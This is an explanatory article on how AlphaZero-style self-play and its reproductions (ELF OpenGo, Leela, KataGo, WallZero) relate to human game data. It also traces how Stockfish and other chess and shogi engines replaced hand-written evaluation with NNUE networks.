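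When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis wrote that the method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They mentioned the changes to the network and the playouts, but gave most of the credit to the new algorithm. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games, and its 60–0 record against professionals shows that such a start did not keep a program at human level once self-play took over. The evidence does indicate that human games were unnecessary for reaching the top rating. Training without them took only a few more hours, according to Silver and colleagues.

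### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero dropped some features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned every training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't do it in chess, shogi or Go. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, and it updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had required each new version to win 55% of its games against the current best before replacing it. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with almost the same settings. According to the first paper, training used 44 million games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go.

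In December 2017, DeepMind reported the results of 100-game matches in chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost eight against Elmo, the world computer shogi champion, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Chess.com covered the chess match under the headline *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, but Stockfish's developers were less convinced by the result.

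Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions in a statement reposted by Pineta, in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He said that giving each program exactly one minute per move made useless the extensive work Stockfish's programmers had put into recognising critical positions and spending extra time on them. He also said that the version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Other critics, chess24 reported, complained that Stockfish had too little hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already analysed. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) added that the fixed minute suited AlphaZero. An open letter on the Stockfish developers' forum, quoted by the blog Chess for All Ages (2018), nevertheless began by calling AlphaZero's win very impressive.

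A year later, the full paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a new and longer match. Stockfish now ran on the same number of processor cores as in the Top Chess Engine Championship, which this version had won in 2016. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* also noted the larger memory and added endgame tablebases.

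| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead by the standard Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero still won clearly, but its lead was about half as large, so some of the critics' complaints may have been justified. Longer thinking time also tends to produce more draws, though, and these alone would shrink the lead. ChessBase called the result roughly the same and gave a lead of 104 points, which doesn't fit the score.

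Silver and colleagues answered other complaints with extra matches. AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and one with a strong opening book. It also won from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship, many of which favour one side. It was still ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which helps address the difference in hardware. Stockfish was written for ordinary processors and couldn't use TPUs, while AlphaZero depended on them, so no machine would have been equally fair to both.

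In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and also beat a second strong engine. In Go it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero, although it trained without the eightfold increase in data that AlphaGo Zero got from rotations and reflections. Its opponent was again an AlphaGo Zero from the shorter run, not the 40-day version that had beaten Master. AlphaZero also reached similar strength each time DeepMind repeated the training.

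These matches establish that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of that time, but not why. AlphaZero had a neural network, Monte Carlo tree search and TPUs, while Stockfish had a hand-written evaluation, alpha-beta search and ordinary processors. Stockfish had not learned to imitate human games either, so its defeat is little evidence about the value of training on them. It is better evidence against the hand-written evaluation, but later versions of Stockfish test that more directly because they kept the search and changed the evaluation.

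### Openings found and dropped in self-play

AlphaGo Zero's training games show roughly what order it learned things in. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. But it was slow to understand ladders, which are chains of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn these early, probably because a person can follow a simple pattern for 30 moves without examining the alternatives at each one.

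AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, but later dropped some of them. At ten hours, the sequence it played most often began with a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played a corner invasion that is common in professional games, but it later played a variation unknown to professionals more often. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so the joseki it shared with professionals are independent evidence that those moves are good. The fact that it dropped a joseki is weaker evidence that the moves are bad, because a program that plays only itself may abandon a sound move for one that is just as good.

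In chess, Silver and colleagues looked for the 12 most common human openings in an online database, each played in more than 100,000 games. AlphaZero found all 12 and played them frequently at some stage of training. The frequent play is more informative than the discovery, because it means the search kept choosing these openings. Even random play would produce the Caro-Kann Defence, for instance, about once in 400 games, since it consists of one move by each side and each side has 20 possible first moves.

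DeepMind also had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish from each of 12 openings, half with each colour, under the disputed 2017 conditions. Over the 1,200 games it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. It won 39 of 50 games as White against the French Defence, but lost seven of 50 as Black in one line of the Sicilian. So AlphaZero went unbeaten in the main match partly because it could choose its own openings.

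In shogi, AlphaZero's play matched human practice less closely. It often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, departing from it on the very first move. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the most successful shogi players in history, said that some of its moves went against shogi theory, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote him in *AlphaZero*, along with the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who thought players would first notice how AlphaZero's pieces swarmed around the enemy king. Silver and colleagues add that AlphaZero was willing to give up pieces early in a game for a long-term advantage.

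### How much human knowledge was left

The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper promised Go "without Human Knowledge", and its abstract described the program as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues listed the exceptions:

- AlphaGo Zero knew the rules. It could work out the position after any sequence of moves, which moves were legal, and when the game was over.
- It used Tromp-Taylor scoring.
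- Its network took in the position as a 19 × 19 grid, matching the board.
- It made use of the fact that the game stays the same if the board is rotated or reflected, or, apart from the points White receives for moving second, if the colours are swapped.

This list is short by the standards of earlier Go programs, which all had a rule against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Filling them is nearly always a terrible move, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn that for itself. The list leaves out one indirect source of help. DeepMind chose the search settings by an automatic procedure that used a network from a preliminary run, so the final program did not start entirely from nothing. AlphaZero reused those settings for chess and shogi.

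Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought the claim that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate was wrong. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) divided what a learning system starts with into algorithms, ways of representing the world, and knowledge. A true blank slate would have almost none of these. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules and the board, but Marcus put more weight on two built-in features missing from DeepMind's list: the tree search, and convolution, which lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. People had also decided that using rotated positions would help in Go and do harm in chess. Most of the team knew Go well, and Fan Hui was a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper.

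Marcus pointed to DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions, and had no tree search. He suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried this program on Go and not reported that it failed. His argument doesn't really depend on that suspicion. If a system with less built-in structure cannot learn Go, then AlphaGo Zero's success supports choosing the right structure in advance. Marcus also doubted that the same structure would be enough beyond games like Go. Even within Go, he expected that a different board size or goal might require training from the beginning.

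Marcus accepted that the programs did not need libraries of human games, so his objection counts only against the stronger claim that they learned *tabula rasa*. The best defence of that phrase is that Silver and colleagues meant it narrowly, since their 2018 paper explained it as learning without "domain-specific human knowledge or data". Tree search and convolution are not specific to Go, and AlphaZero used the same convolutional network in chess, where it fits the rules less well because a pawn's options depend on where it stands. On that reading the claim is close to true, with the main exception that the programs were given the rules. But a general method can still be a human contribution, and people had spent decades finding out that tree search works for board games.

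MuZero removed most of AlphaZero's remaining dependence on being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) identified three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: to produce the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with a network that learned to predict what mattered for choosing a move (the reward, the value and the policy) without having to reconstruct the board. MuZero still received the legal moves in the current position and the final result from the real game. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, where its learned model also still worked in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training.

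The same algorithm then set a new record across 57 Atari games. This goes against Marcus's prediction that a system that could play both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone. But Schrittwieser and colleagues still chose different numbers of simulations and different treatments of future rewards for the two kinds of game. In chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly, and a person had to know the rules of chess to see that this was necessary.

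The experiments mostly support Marcus on tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method without search, the program learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. After training, searching longer helped MuZero only a little in Atari but was still very important in Go. Between AlphaGo and MuZero, DeepMind removed the human games, the hand-made features and most uses of the rules, but every version kept the search designed by its engineers.

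## Independent reproductions and what leaving out human data costs

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or trained networks, so outsiders could check the result only by building their own versions, which several groups did. Their records also give the best available estimates of how much computation human games would have saved.

### ELF OpenGo

A Facebook team rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and described the system in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019). The system used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for self-play and eight more for training. It started from random weights, played about 20 million games in 16 days, and reached superhuman strength after nine days.

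DeepMind's papers left some settings unspecified, including the search's exploration constant c. The team therefore tested values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in short training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best.

A prototype of ELF OpenGo beat four professionals from the world's top 30 by 20 games to none. It had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the professionals had unlimited time. Nobody can reproduce the prototype network because the team changed its code during training. The evidence that the reproducible network is superhuman is indirect, since it rests on Tian and colleagues rating that network about 150 Elo points above the prototype.

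The team also studied the trouble with ladders that DeepMind had reported, testing the network throughout training on 100 ladder positions they had collected. The network improved unevenly, got worse for a time whenever the team reduced the size of the training steps, and still made mistakes at the end. Searching four times as long helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. Tian and colleagues suspect that a convolutional network has no natural way to represent a ladder and memorises particular cases instead. The professionals gained the advantage in some games through such weaknesses but could not keep it.

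Tian and colleagues also found that the network learned middlegame and endgame moves at nearly the same rate, and that openings lagged mainly because of a problem early in training. They had expected it to learn endgames first and openings last, with knowledge spreading backwards from finished games. Progress was also less steady than DeepMind had reported. A rating based only on games between successive versions rose almost continuously, but a tournament among all the versions showed a period when the program got weaker.

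### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program started by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, relied on volunteers who donated GPU time over several years. In April 2018 it was still much weaker than ELF OpenGo's prototype, which beat it 980–18. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF's final one when both searched the same number of positions, but they were also twice as deep and therefore slower.

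Leela Zero trained partly on games generated by ELF's networks, so it is not a fully independent reproduction. Those games also came from self-play, so they added no human moves. Leela Zero's total training compute is uncertain because bugs slowed the first 10–15% of the run and some of the training games are no longer online.

Leela Chess Zero took the same volunteer approach to chess, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) counts it as a success. Wu notes that by 2019 its developers had added a way for the network to combine information from the whole board. Because of this difference from AlphaZero, the project's success is better evidence for the general method than for DeepMind's particular settings.

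### How KataGo cut the cost

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo to find out how much of this computation was necessary. KataGo started from random play and trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, playing 4.2 million games. It then won 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. Wu estimates that KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, compared with 74 for ELF.

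Estimates of AlphaZero's training compute vary. Wu gives 41 TPU-years for its main Go run, while *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or 171 TPU-years. On 5,000 TPUs, these would take about 3 and 12.5 days, so the estimates probably cover different lengths of training.

To see where KataGo's savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in shorter runs of about two days and estimated how much longer each run would need to reach the same strength:

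| Technique removed | Specific to Go | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Extra exploration, removed from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |
| Whole-board information inside the network | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |

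Multiplying the factors gives a speedup of about 3.6 times from the general techniques and 2.6 times from the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 times overall, assuming the gains are independent. This is well short of the 50-fold difference from ELF. Wu suspects that some techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

The first technique eases a conflict in AlphaZero's training between searching longer and playing more games. The policy needs long searches, because a short one seldom improves on the network's own choice. But long searches leave less computation for playing games, and the value network needs many of them because each provides only one result. At first, KataGo searched up to 600 positions on a random quarter of its turns and only 100 on the rest, an average of 225 per turn, and used only the fully searched turns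 for training. The same computation therefore produces about 2.7 times as many games as searching 600 positions every time, but a third fewer training positions.

The second technique deals with the random noise that AlphaZero adds to its searches. Most moves that the search tries because of this noise are bad, but the network still learns to imitate the visits they receive. KataGo gives such moves a minimum number of visits, then subtracts the extra ones from the training target unless the search found that the move was good.

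Predicting who will own each point helps to locate mistakes. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of the final territory shows which part of the board was responsible, but the result alone does not.

### Whether KataGo still learns from the rules alone

The ownership map needs no information beyond the rules, because the program already has to work out who controls each point to decide who won. A person had to realise that predicting the map would help, but that is a choice about how to train the program rather than knowledge of good moves.

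KataGo's Go-specific inputs include the number of liberties of each group (the empty points next to it), up to three, and the stones that a ladder can capture. They also include the areas that would stay safe however many moves the opponent made in a row, calculated with an algorithm from 1976. People wrote the code for these inputs because they knew which features matter in Go. ELF had to learn about ladders from its own games and never mastered them, whereas KataGo's network receives them already worked out. KataGo's reward also includes a small bonus for a larger winning margin, which Wu added to make the program more useful for analysis and handicap games.

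KataGo used no human games, but it still relied on some human knowledge of Go. When Wu removed the Go-specific inputs and the passing rules, the program still learned, but it was 161 Elo points weaker for the same amount of computation. The inputs sped up learning but weren't necessary, at least up to the roughly professional level that these shorter runs reached.

### What a human start would save

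Human games can be treated as a shortcut in the same way, and Wu's records can be used to estimate roughly how much of KataGo's training those games could have replaced. KataGo started with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved. Wu estimates that the computation needed to evaluate a position is proportional to the number of blocks in the network times the square of its width. The table assumes that every game needed the same number of evaluations.

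| Network | Strength by the end of the stage | Games in the stage | Relative cost per game | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, width 96 | Strong to top amateur | 0.4 million | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| 10 blocks, width 128 | Strong professional | 0.6 million | 0.13 | 3.1% |
| 15 blocks, width 192 | Superhuman | 1.5 million | 0.42 | 26.1% |
| 20 blocks, width 256 | Superhuman, above ELF | 1.7 million | 1 | 70.1% |

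If KataGo had reached strong professional level by imitating human games, without using any computation to do so, and had then improved exactly as it did, it would have skipped the first two stages and saved about 4% of the computation. If imitation had only brought it to the level of a top amateur, it would have saved under 1%. Measured in GPU time, skipping the first two stages would have saved about 6%, because KataGo used 16 GPUs for self-play in the first two days and 24 afterwards, so those stages took 28 of about 440 GPU-days.

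These percentages are low partly because Wu used small networks while the program was weak. AlphaGo Zero used a full-sized network from the start and took up to 24 hours to overtake the network trained on human games, so starting with human games could have saved up to a third of its three-day run. The assumption that training would continue in the same way may also be wrong, since a network might have to unlearn human habits.

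ELF OpenGo's records also suggest that human games would be useful for only a short period. Its agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46% after a twelfth of the training, but it kept getting stronger long after that.

Human games are much more useful to someone who wants a strong program on a small budget, because imitating them provides most of the playing strength. Crazyhouse is a chess variant in which players can drop captured pieces back onto the board, as in shogi. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) introduced CrazyAra, a program that learned only by imitation, from 569,537 human games in a day and a half. Combined with tree search, it beat the 2017 world champion Justin Tan 4–1, although Tan was rated more than 400 points above the average player in its training games. Even after further training on games between engines,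 it won three, drew one and lost six of ten long games against the chess engine Stockfish.

Human games take work to prepare, though. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes how an agent for an online strategy game first learned from human replays because its developers had little computing power. Random play almost never captured the enemy general, so it produced hardly any wins to learn from. But players sat idle in many of the 347,000 replays, and an agent trained on those learned to do nothing, so the developers kept only 16,320 games. Imitating these took the agent to about the top 150 on the game's public ranking, and self-play then carried it to about the top 100.

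### The missing direct test

Czech (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, took a network trained on human games and trained it further through a million games of self-play. This took 18 days on three GPUs. The new version beat a Stockfish adapted to crazyhouse, with 61 wins, 3 draws and 36 losses.

That is about 54 GPU-days, roughly a tenth of what KataGo used, but the comparison shows little about how much starting from human games helped. Crazyhouse games are short and usually decisive, so self-play takes less compute, and the two programs faced different opponents. Czech set out to learn whether such a program could match Stockfish, not to compare it with one that started from random weights.

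Neither DeepMind's experiments nor the crazyhouse projects compared starting from human games with starting from random play using the same amount of computation. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) still listed the question as open for chess. According to the book, starting from human games should produce a strong engine in much less time, but there is no reason to expect it to help produce the strongest possible engine. This agrees with the calculation from KataGo's records, but neither can replace a direct comparison.

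Such an experiment could also test whether human games make a program stronger in the end, and not only quicker to train. Czech points out that human games come from many players with different styles, which makes a network less likely to miss an important idea. A program that plays only itself may instead get caught in a cycle.

### Warm starts without human games

Ordinary search methods that need only the rules of the game can provide some of the help that human games give at the beginning of training. An untrained network's values are meaningless, so the first searches have little to guide them. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, replaced or supplemented those values for the first five of 100 rounds of training. One method played each position out at random and used the result, as Go programs had done before neural networks. Another,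 RAVE, gathers statistics faster by counting a move's result even when the player made it later in the simulated game.

Wang and colleagues trained each version eight times on 6 × 6 boards in Connect Four, Othello and Gobang, where the aim is to get four stones in a row. In Gobang, most of the versions with a warm start finished about 150 Elo points above the ordinary one. In Othello, random playouts alone made no difference. Combining playouts, RAVE and the network's own value worked well in all three games. Wang and colleagues call the gains moderate, and the games are far smaller than chess or Go. Still, the benefit lasted long after the warm start had ended, so comparing a human start only with a random one would overstate what the human games themselves contribute.

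Programs can also save time by starting some training games from later positions instead of an empty board, and this does not require records of human play either. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* lists several such methods, including one that begins near the end of the game and gradually moves the starting point back.

### WallGo, a game with little human expertise to copy

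WallGo had no long record of expert games to imitate, so *WallZero* (Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues, 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program by self-play. The game became known in May 2025 through the Netflix series *The Devil's Plan*, in which Lee Sedol was a contestant. Two players each have four stones on a 7 × 7 board. On every turn, a player moves one stone by up to two squares and builds a wall beside it, trying to enclose more territory than the opponent.

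Training the two WallGo networks took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or some 15 days on four old consumer GPUs. The small network trained first, and the larger one learned from its games before continuing with its own self-play. The larger network then won all eight games against two Taiwanese Go professionals, enclosing on average about twice as much territory as they did. This is weaker evidence of superhuman play than AlphaGo's matches, because the professionals were experts at Go and had learned WallGo in a few practice games.

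WallZero also developed strategies that nobody had taught it. In one position, it gave the opponent an extra point of territory to keep a stone closer to the fighting in the centre. When Chen and colleagues had the program play on from there, it won by one point, but it lost by one after the more obvious move.

The program relied on more than the bare rules. Chen and colleagues trained four small networks for the same time with different inputs and had them play each other. The network that received only the stones, the walls and whose turn it was won 11% of its games. A second network also received a map of the current territory and won 27%. A third also received a map of the squares each player could reach in one turn and won 79%. The program could have worked out those squares from the rules, but supplying them helped greatly with this amount of training. There were no expert games to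 learn from, but the program still benefited from people's understanding of what mattered in WallGo.

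## Chess and shogi engine records: the end of hand-written evaluation

Chess programmers spent decades writing their understanding of the game into engines, far more of it than WallZero's two maps contained. They then deleted much of this hand-written knowledge.

### What grandmasters gave Deep Blue

Deep Blue's evaluation recognised about 8,000 features of a position. The engineers set most of the weights by hand, but Gerald Tesauro, who had written TD-Gammon, used expert games to adjust the weights for part of the king-safety evaluation automatically. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, played practice games against the machine and told the engineers what it misjudged. He also did much of the work on the opening book, which held about 4,000 positions, along with Illescas, Fedorowicz and de Firmian.

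Deep Blue also had an "extended book", which summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. In a position from those games, the program gave a bonus to moves that grandmasters had often chosen, then searched as usual. If one move's bonus was unusually large, the program could play that move without searching. It used these records while choosing a move and did not learn to imitate them, so it could reject a popular move when its search found a better one.

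### Scoring a position by hand

A hand-written evaluation has to account for features changing in value as pieces leave the board. In a 2013 question-and-answer session for the publisher Quality Chess, the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman explained that most top engines gave each feature one value for a full board and another for a board with only kings and pawns, then interpolated between the two. In his example, a knight worth four pawns on a full board and three in a pawn ending is worth 3.5 with half the material left.

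Suppose White has given up a knight for three pawns. One of White's pawns is a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion, but White's king is exposed. With Kaufman's values for the knight and invented ones for the rest, the engine adds up the position like this, in pawns from White's side:

| Feature | Full board | Kings and pawns only | Half the material left |
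|---|---|---|---|
| White's three extra pawns | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Black's extra knight | −4.0 | −3.0 | −3.5 |
| White's passed pawn | +0.4 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| White's exposed king | −1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | −1.8 | +1.6 | −0.1 |

With half the material left, the engine rates the position as very slightly better for Black. If exchanges would leave only a quarter of the material, the total rises to +0.75, so an engine playing White will look for exchanges. A programmer can also reverse the half-material evaluation by raising the passed pawn's value in the ending from 1.6 to 2.0, which brings the total to +0.1 and so slightly favors White.

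### Kaufman's tests

Kaufman's job on the chess engine Rybka was to choose such numbers. He described the work to Shahade (2008), in *Interview With an American Medallist*. He received a file listing the terms in the evaluation, assigned values to them, and added terms he thought were missing. One of his additions counted pawn islands, groups of pawns separated by empty files. Another, for endings with queens, made the progress of a passed pawn matter more than the number of pawns.

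Chess books were little help in choosing the values, because their principles often contradict each other in a real game. Kaufman therefore had Rybka play against itself with and without each proposed change. A principle might matter only once in every few hundred games, so a typical test took 100,000 games, or just over a day at one second per game.

Many of the principles turned out to be wrong or nearly worthless. Pawn islands deserved only a tiny weight, while a knight on a very good square was worth far more than Kaufman had guessed. He later told Quality Chess that the supposed advantage of queen and knight over queen and bishop was nearly impossible to find in computer results. Giving up material for faster development worked even against strong engines, though he had believed it worked mainly because human opponents make mistakes.

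These tests measured how much a term improved Rybka's play, which can differ from its importance in chess. A pawn island often contains a weak pawn that the engine already penalises under another term, and its search may find the consequences of other weaknesses without a dedicated term. The results still show that an expert who was good at suggesting what to test was a poor judge of the weights.

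*The New Chess World Champion*, a blog post about Kaufman and his engines, partly credits his testing for Rybka's large gain in strength from version 2.3.1 to version 3. Kaufman then joined Don Dailey on Komodo, which won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) three times. Komodo spent more of its time on evaluation than its rivals. Kaufman thought this made it worse at fast chess, where tactics dominate, but better in long games.

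### People choose the features, machines set the weights

Shogi programmers automated the setting of evaluation weights earlier and more completely than chess programmers did. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, wrote Bonanza, which won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006. Hoki chose the kinds of features the program would evaluate, mainly the positions of a king and two other pieces relative to each other. The program then set the weights from the games of strong human players, most of them professionals.

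For each position in those games, Bonanza ran a short search after every legal move. Training reduced a penalty of the form

Σ T(v(m) − v(m*))

where m* is the move the human played, v is the value the search returns, and the sum runs over all the other moves m. The function T rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the human's move scores 0.2 and an alternative scores 0.5, the penalty for that alternative is high. Training then changes the weights of the features that separate the two resulting positions until the human's move comes out ahead. This is a form of imitation learning, but it produces an evaluation instead of a policy network, and the engine can search much deeper in play than it did in training. Later versions adjusted more than 40 million weights, far too many for anyone to set by hand, and Bonanza won the championship again in 2013.

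Makoto Takizawa's elmo, the 2017 champion that AlphaZero later beat, kept hand-designed features but learned from games between engines. It paired a trained evaluation with the alpha-beta search of another shogi engine, YaneuraOu. Its training combined the value found by a deeper search with the final result of the game. If the deeper search gives a player a 60% chance of winning and the player wins, equal weighting produces a target of 80%. The search value is less noisy than a single result, but it inherits the engine's errors. Top shogi engines were therefore already learning from self-play before AlphaZero.

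The chess engine Stockfish judged every proposed change by the results of public test games. Gary Linscott created its testing system, Fishtest, in 2013. Anyone can submit a patch, and volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, first in fast games and then in slower ones. The test stops once the results are clear enough either way. A patch worth two Elo points raises the expected score only from 50% to 50.3%. If half the games are draws, chance typically moves the score by about one percentage point over 1,000 games, so detecting such a patch takes tens of thousands of games.

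Fishtest also tuned weights directly. It shifted many of them slightly in random directions, played that version against one with the opposite shifts, and moved the weights a little towards the winner's. In 2020 people still proposed the features in Stockfish's evaluation, but they kept features based on game results rather than grandmasters' opinions.

### How NNUE works

Neural networks were slow, which was a serious disadvantage for an engine like Stockfish. In the 2017 match, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000. With a network as slow as AlphaZero's, Stockfish's alpha-beta search would have been much shallower.

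NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", solves this problem by exploiting how little the board changes in one move. Yu Nasu introduced it in shogi in 2018. The first version in Stockfish had 40,960 inputs for each side. Each input stands for one combination of that side's king square, another piece and that piece's square, so at most 30 are active at any time. Each active input adds its 256 weights to a running list of 256 sums.

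When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the engine subtracts the weights for the knight on f3 and adds those for the knight on e5. This takes 512 additions and subtractions for each side's list of numbers, whereas recalculating a list from scratch with 30 pieces would take 7,680. A king move changes all the inputs for its own side, so the engine has to recalculate that side's list. A few much smaller layers turn the two lists into a single score and can account for combinations of pieces in ways that a simple weighted sum can't.

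The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* explains that a graphics card would be impractical because sending it each position would take too long.

On 6 August 2020, the Stockfish team announced that NNUE was in the engine's code and reported two tests against the hand-written evaluation:

| | One thread | Eight threads |
|---|---|---|
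| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Wins for NNUE | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Draws | 27,264 | 24,567 |
| Losses | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Elo gain | 93 | 89 |

NNUE achieved this gain even though it roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Better evaluation of each position more than made up for searching fewer of them. Both sides used the same type of search and the same hardware, so the result is much better evidence against the hand-written evaluation than AlphaZero's victory was.

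Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation at first. Later that month, the developers made the engine use NNUE only when material was fairly balanced and the faster hand-written formula otherwise. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this gained about 20 Elo points. Stockfish 12, released in September, was the first official version to include NNUE.

### Where the training positions came from

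An evaluation network learns from positions labelled with scores, and those labels could still contain human chess knowledge. Stockfish's first networks learned from millions of positions that the engine itself had scored using searches of moderate depth. At first, those searches used the hand-written formula to evaluate the positions where they stopped. The networks were therefore learning partly from decades of human work, although the search had corrected some of the formula's mistakes.

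Komodo's developers chose to train the networks for a new version, Dragon, entirely on Komodo's games and evaluations, as Kaufman wrote in *Komodo 14.1 Release and Dragon Announcement* (2020). He expected a gain of 150 to 200 Elo points. After Dragon won the World Computer Chess Championship in 2022, Kaufman (2022) said the large amount of chess knowledge in Komodo's evaluation had been both an advantage and a challenge in training the network. He added that reinforcement learning for Dragon was still "in its infancy".

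Leela Chess Zero, the volunteer project that had reproduced AlphaZero's method, published its self-play data under an open licence. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that on 14 June 2021 Stockfish had adopted a network trained on this data. The network in Stockfish 14, released the next month, was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. Connor McMonigle, an engine developer, wrote in the forum thread *NNUE training set generation* that most of the evaluations came from Leela.

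| Version | Evaluation | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12, September 2020 | NNUE and hand-written formula | Mostly Stockfish's own searches |
| Stockfish 14, July 2021 | Larger NNUE and hand-written formula | Leela for most positions, Stockfish for the rest |
| Stockfish 16.1, February 2024 | Two NNUE networks | Leela's data still in use |
| Stockfish 18, January 2026 | NNUE with added inputs for threats | Over 100 billion positions from Leela |
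| Stockfish 19, September 2026 | One NNUE network with added inputs for pairs of pawns | Hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network |

DeepMind's self-play method first beat Stockfish, and Leela, an open copy of that method, later provided training data for Stockfish. Because Leela had started from random play, Stockfish no longer relied, even indirectly, on human judgments of a position's value. Leela still had to be built first, and its much slower network did the heavy computation in advance so that Stockfish's small network could be fast during a game.

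Not everyone counted this as Stockfish's own achievement. A post in the 2021 forum thread *Stockfish 14 release round the corner* quotes Graham Banks of the engine rating list CCRL as saying that his group tested only NNUE engines whose networks had learned from the engine's own games. A contributor to another thread, *Best practices for NNUE training data generation?*, argued that hand-written evaluations had made engines naturally diverse, and that they would become more alike if everyone used Leela's data. They also thought that nobody yet properly understood what makes good training data.

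The chess engine Zevra learned from its own games, with no labels from a hand-written evaluation or any other engine, according to *Zevra Self-Play Training Data*. Each generation's best network produced the games used to train the next network from scratch. The process started with an earlier Zevra network, not with random play.

### Deleting the formula

By July 2023, Stockfish used its hand-written evaluation only to score positions quickly when one side had an overwhelming material advantage. The developers then removed it. In an explanation reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they called it probably the best evaluation of its class but unimportant to the engine's strength. It made up roughly a quarter of the code. They had kept it unchanged through five releases in case they could draw new inputs for the network from it, but they never did.

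Stockfish's developers ran three tests of 100,000 games each, and the version without the hand-written formula lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. These losses were tiny but statistically clear, but the developers accepted them in return for simpler code. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without the formula. A second, smaller network took over scoring easily decided positions, but Stockfish 19 dropped it because it had made the engine weaker in some positions.

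The two-point loss measured only what the hand-written evaluation added once Stockfish relied almost entirely on a better one. It had been worth more in 2020, when it was Stockfish's whole evaluation and the engine was strong enough to win the TCEC.

Some users objected for a different reason. In Marek Soszynski's forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), the developer of ShashChess, an engine based on Stockfish, called the removal a very bad idea. He accepted that NNUE was stronger but saw it as a black box with thousands of unknown factors. The old formula had terms that matched the ideas in strategy books, so a player could compare its score with the network's and see where human understanding ended. A programmer could also switch terms off to make an opponent that played like a weaker human, whereas Stockfish's own handicap mode made random errors.

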